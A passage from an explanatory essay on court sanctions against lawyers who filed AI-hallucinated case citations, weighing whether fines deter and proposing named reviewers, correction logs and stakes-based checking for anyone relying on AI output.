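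Fee awards pay the other side for finding errors. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opponents need this incentive because they often miss fake citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota case, the plaintiff's lawyer did not check the defendant's citations because he thought he had the winning argument. In another case, the opponent flagged one false quotation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) put the number of false citations at eight or more. The judge had already noticed the problem and was waiting to see whether the opponent would cite fake cases too.

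Harsher measures can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In a California class action, the judge fined the lawyer only $250 but also found him unfit to represent the class, which delayed a settlement (Duane Morris, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*, 2026). In the Oregon case with the 15% share, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) notes evidence that the client took part, which makes dismissal easier to defend. Without such evidence, it would be better to make the lawyer pay and let the client correct the filing.

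### Do penalties deter?

Legal writing professor Alberto Rodriguez (2026) describes an "alarming rise" in fictitious AI output in lawyers' filings despite the sanctions in *Mata*. Some lawyers repeat the offense. A Pennsylvania lawyer paid $2,500 for unchecked AI citations and later received a $5,000 penalty for doing it again, according to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026). Withers's lead lawyer apologized to Aycock in January 2026 and filed nonexistent cases in another court that March. She had not yet been fined, so her case is evidence only about the effect of a hearing and an apology.

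These examples don't show that penalties fail, because courts don't write decisions about lawyers who read about a fine and then checked their citations. The rising count doesn't show it either. Suppose courts catch 100 filings with bad citations one year and 200 the next, while the number of AI-assisted filings grows from 10,000 to 40,000. If courts caught a quarter of the bad filings in the first year and half in the second, there were 400 bad filings each year. The count doubled, but the share of AI-assisted filings with bad citations fell from 4% to 1%. Better models, rather than penalties, could explain that fall.

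To isolate the effect of a penalty, researchers would need to take random samples of filings from before and after a change, check them all in the same way, and compare them with filings from similar courts where nothing changed. They could study Florida's rule this way by comparing filings there from before and after June 15 with filings in a neighboring state, and looking separately at the Florida courts that already had local AI rules. The samples would have to be large. If the share of bad filings fell from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more to compare it with the change in another state.

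Modest fines might not do much to make lawyers check their citations. As a rough calculation, checking 30 citations at three minutes each takes 90 minutes, which costs $450 at $300 an hour. If skipping the check carries a 2% chance of a $2,500 fine, the expected fine is only $50. For the expected fine alone to justify checking, the fine would have to exceed $22,500 or the chance of getting one would have to exceed 18%. Lawyers also risk their reputation and their license, so the real incentive is stronger. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. If the same is true of careless lawyers, courts would gain more from routinely looking up citations than from larger fines.

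### A reviewer, a correction log and the stakes

Anyone who publishes or acts on AI-generated claims can adopt the courts' main idea and name one person who answers for each output. "The research team" is too vague, because each member can assume that another checked. The named person needs enough time to read the sources and the authority to hold back the output. In the Pennsylvania case with the eight false citations, the lawyer admitted her wrongful reliance and fired a junior colleague. If a junior employee can't delay a filing, making them the reviewer mostly gives the firm someone to blame. Nobody reads each of a customer service chatbot's answers before customers see them, so the named person could be the manager who approved the system and reviews a sample of its answers every week.

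The second lesson is to keep a log of corrections and send them to the people who relied on the claim. If the ferry figure changes from 14 to 11, the entry should list both numbers, the reason, the date, and everyone who received the report. The consultant then has to tell them, including the newspaper that printed the figure. He should also check whether his conclusion still holds, to avoid repeating the mistake in *Leiske* of changing the punctuation but leaving the error.

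When a court's decision discusses fake citations, the legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis already put a warning at the top and try to leave those citations unlinked, according to the UNC Law Library. Lexis also plans to state the type of error in each citation. This works better than deleting the decision, because a reader who has seen the fake case elsewhere can find out that it is fake. But the warnings cover only errors that a court has written about.

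Checks should also depend on what happens if the claim is wrong and how easily someone could undo the damage. The council can correct a wrong ticket price on its website in a minute, so one person's quick look is enough. The breakdown figure needs more checking because the council can't easily restore the ferry company's contract after the company has sold its boat. A second person should read the log independently, and the council should show the company the figure before voting, since the company has every reason to find a mistake in it.

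One objection is that people can sign without checking. They click "I have read the terms" without reading them, and a reviewer with 50 reports to approve by Friday may sign the same way. The local lawyers in Mississippi had signed, and in *Leiske* there was a policy, a training program and an expert in charge. A signature may even make things worse if it leads later readers to skip their own checks.

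This is a good objection to relying on signatures alone, but even an empty signature identifies who has to explain what happened. Will ordered the lawyer in *Leiske* to state under oath who had entered the prompts, how the AI text got into the brief, and whether he had read the cases before "correcting" it. Without a signature, she would have had to find out whom to ask first. The council can also make an empty signature riskier by picking three claims at random from each signed report and asking the reviewer to point to the passage that supports each one. A reviewer who has read the sources can do this in a few minutes.
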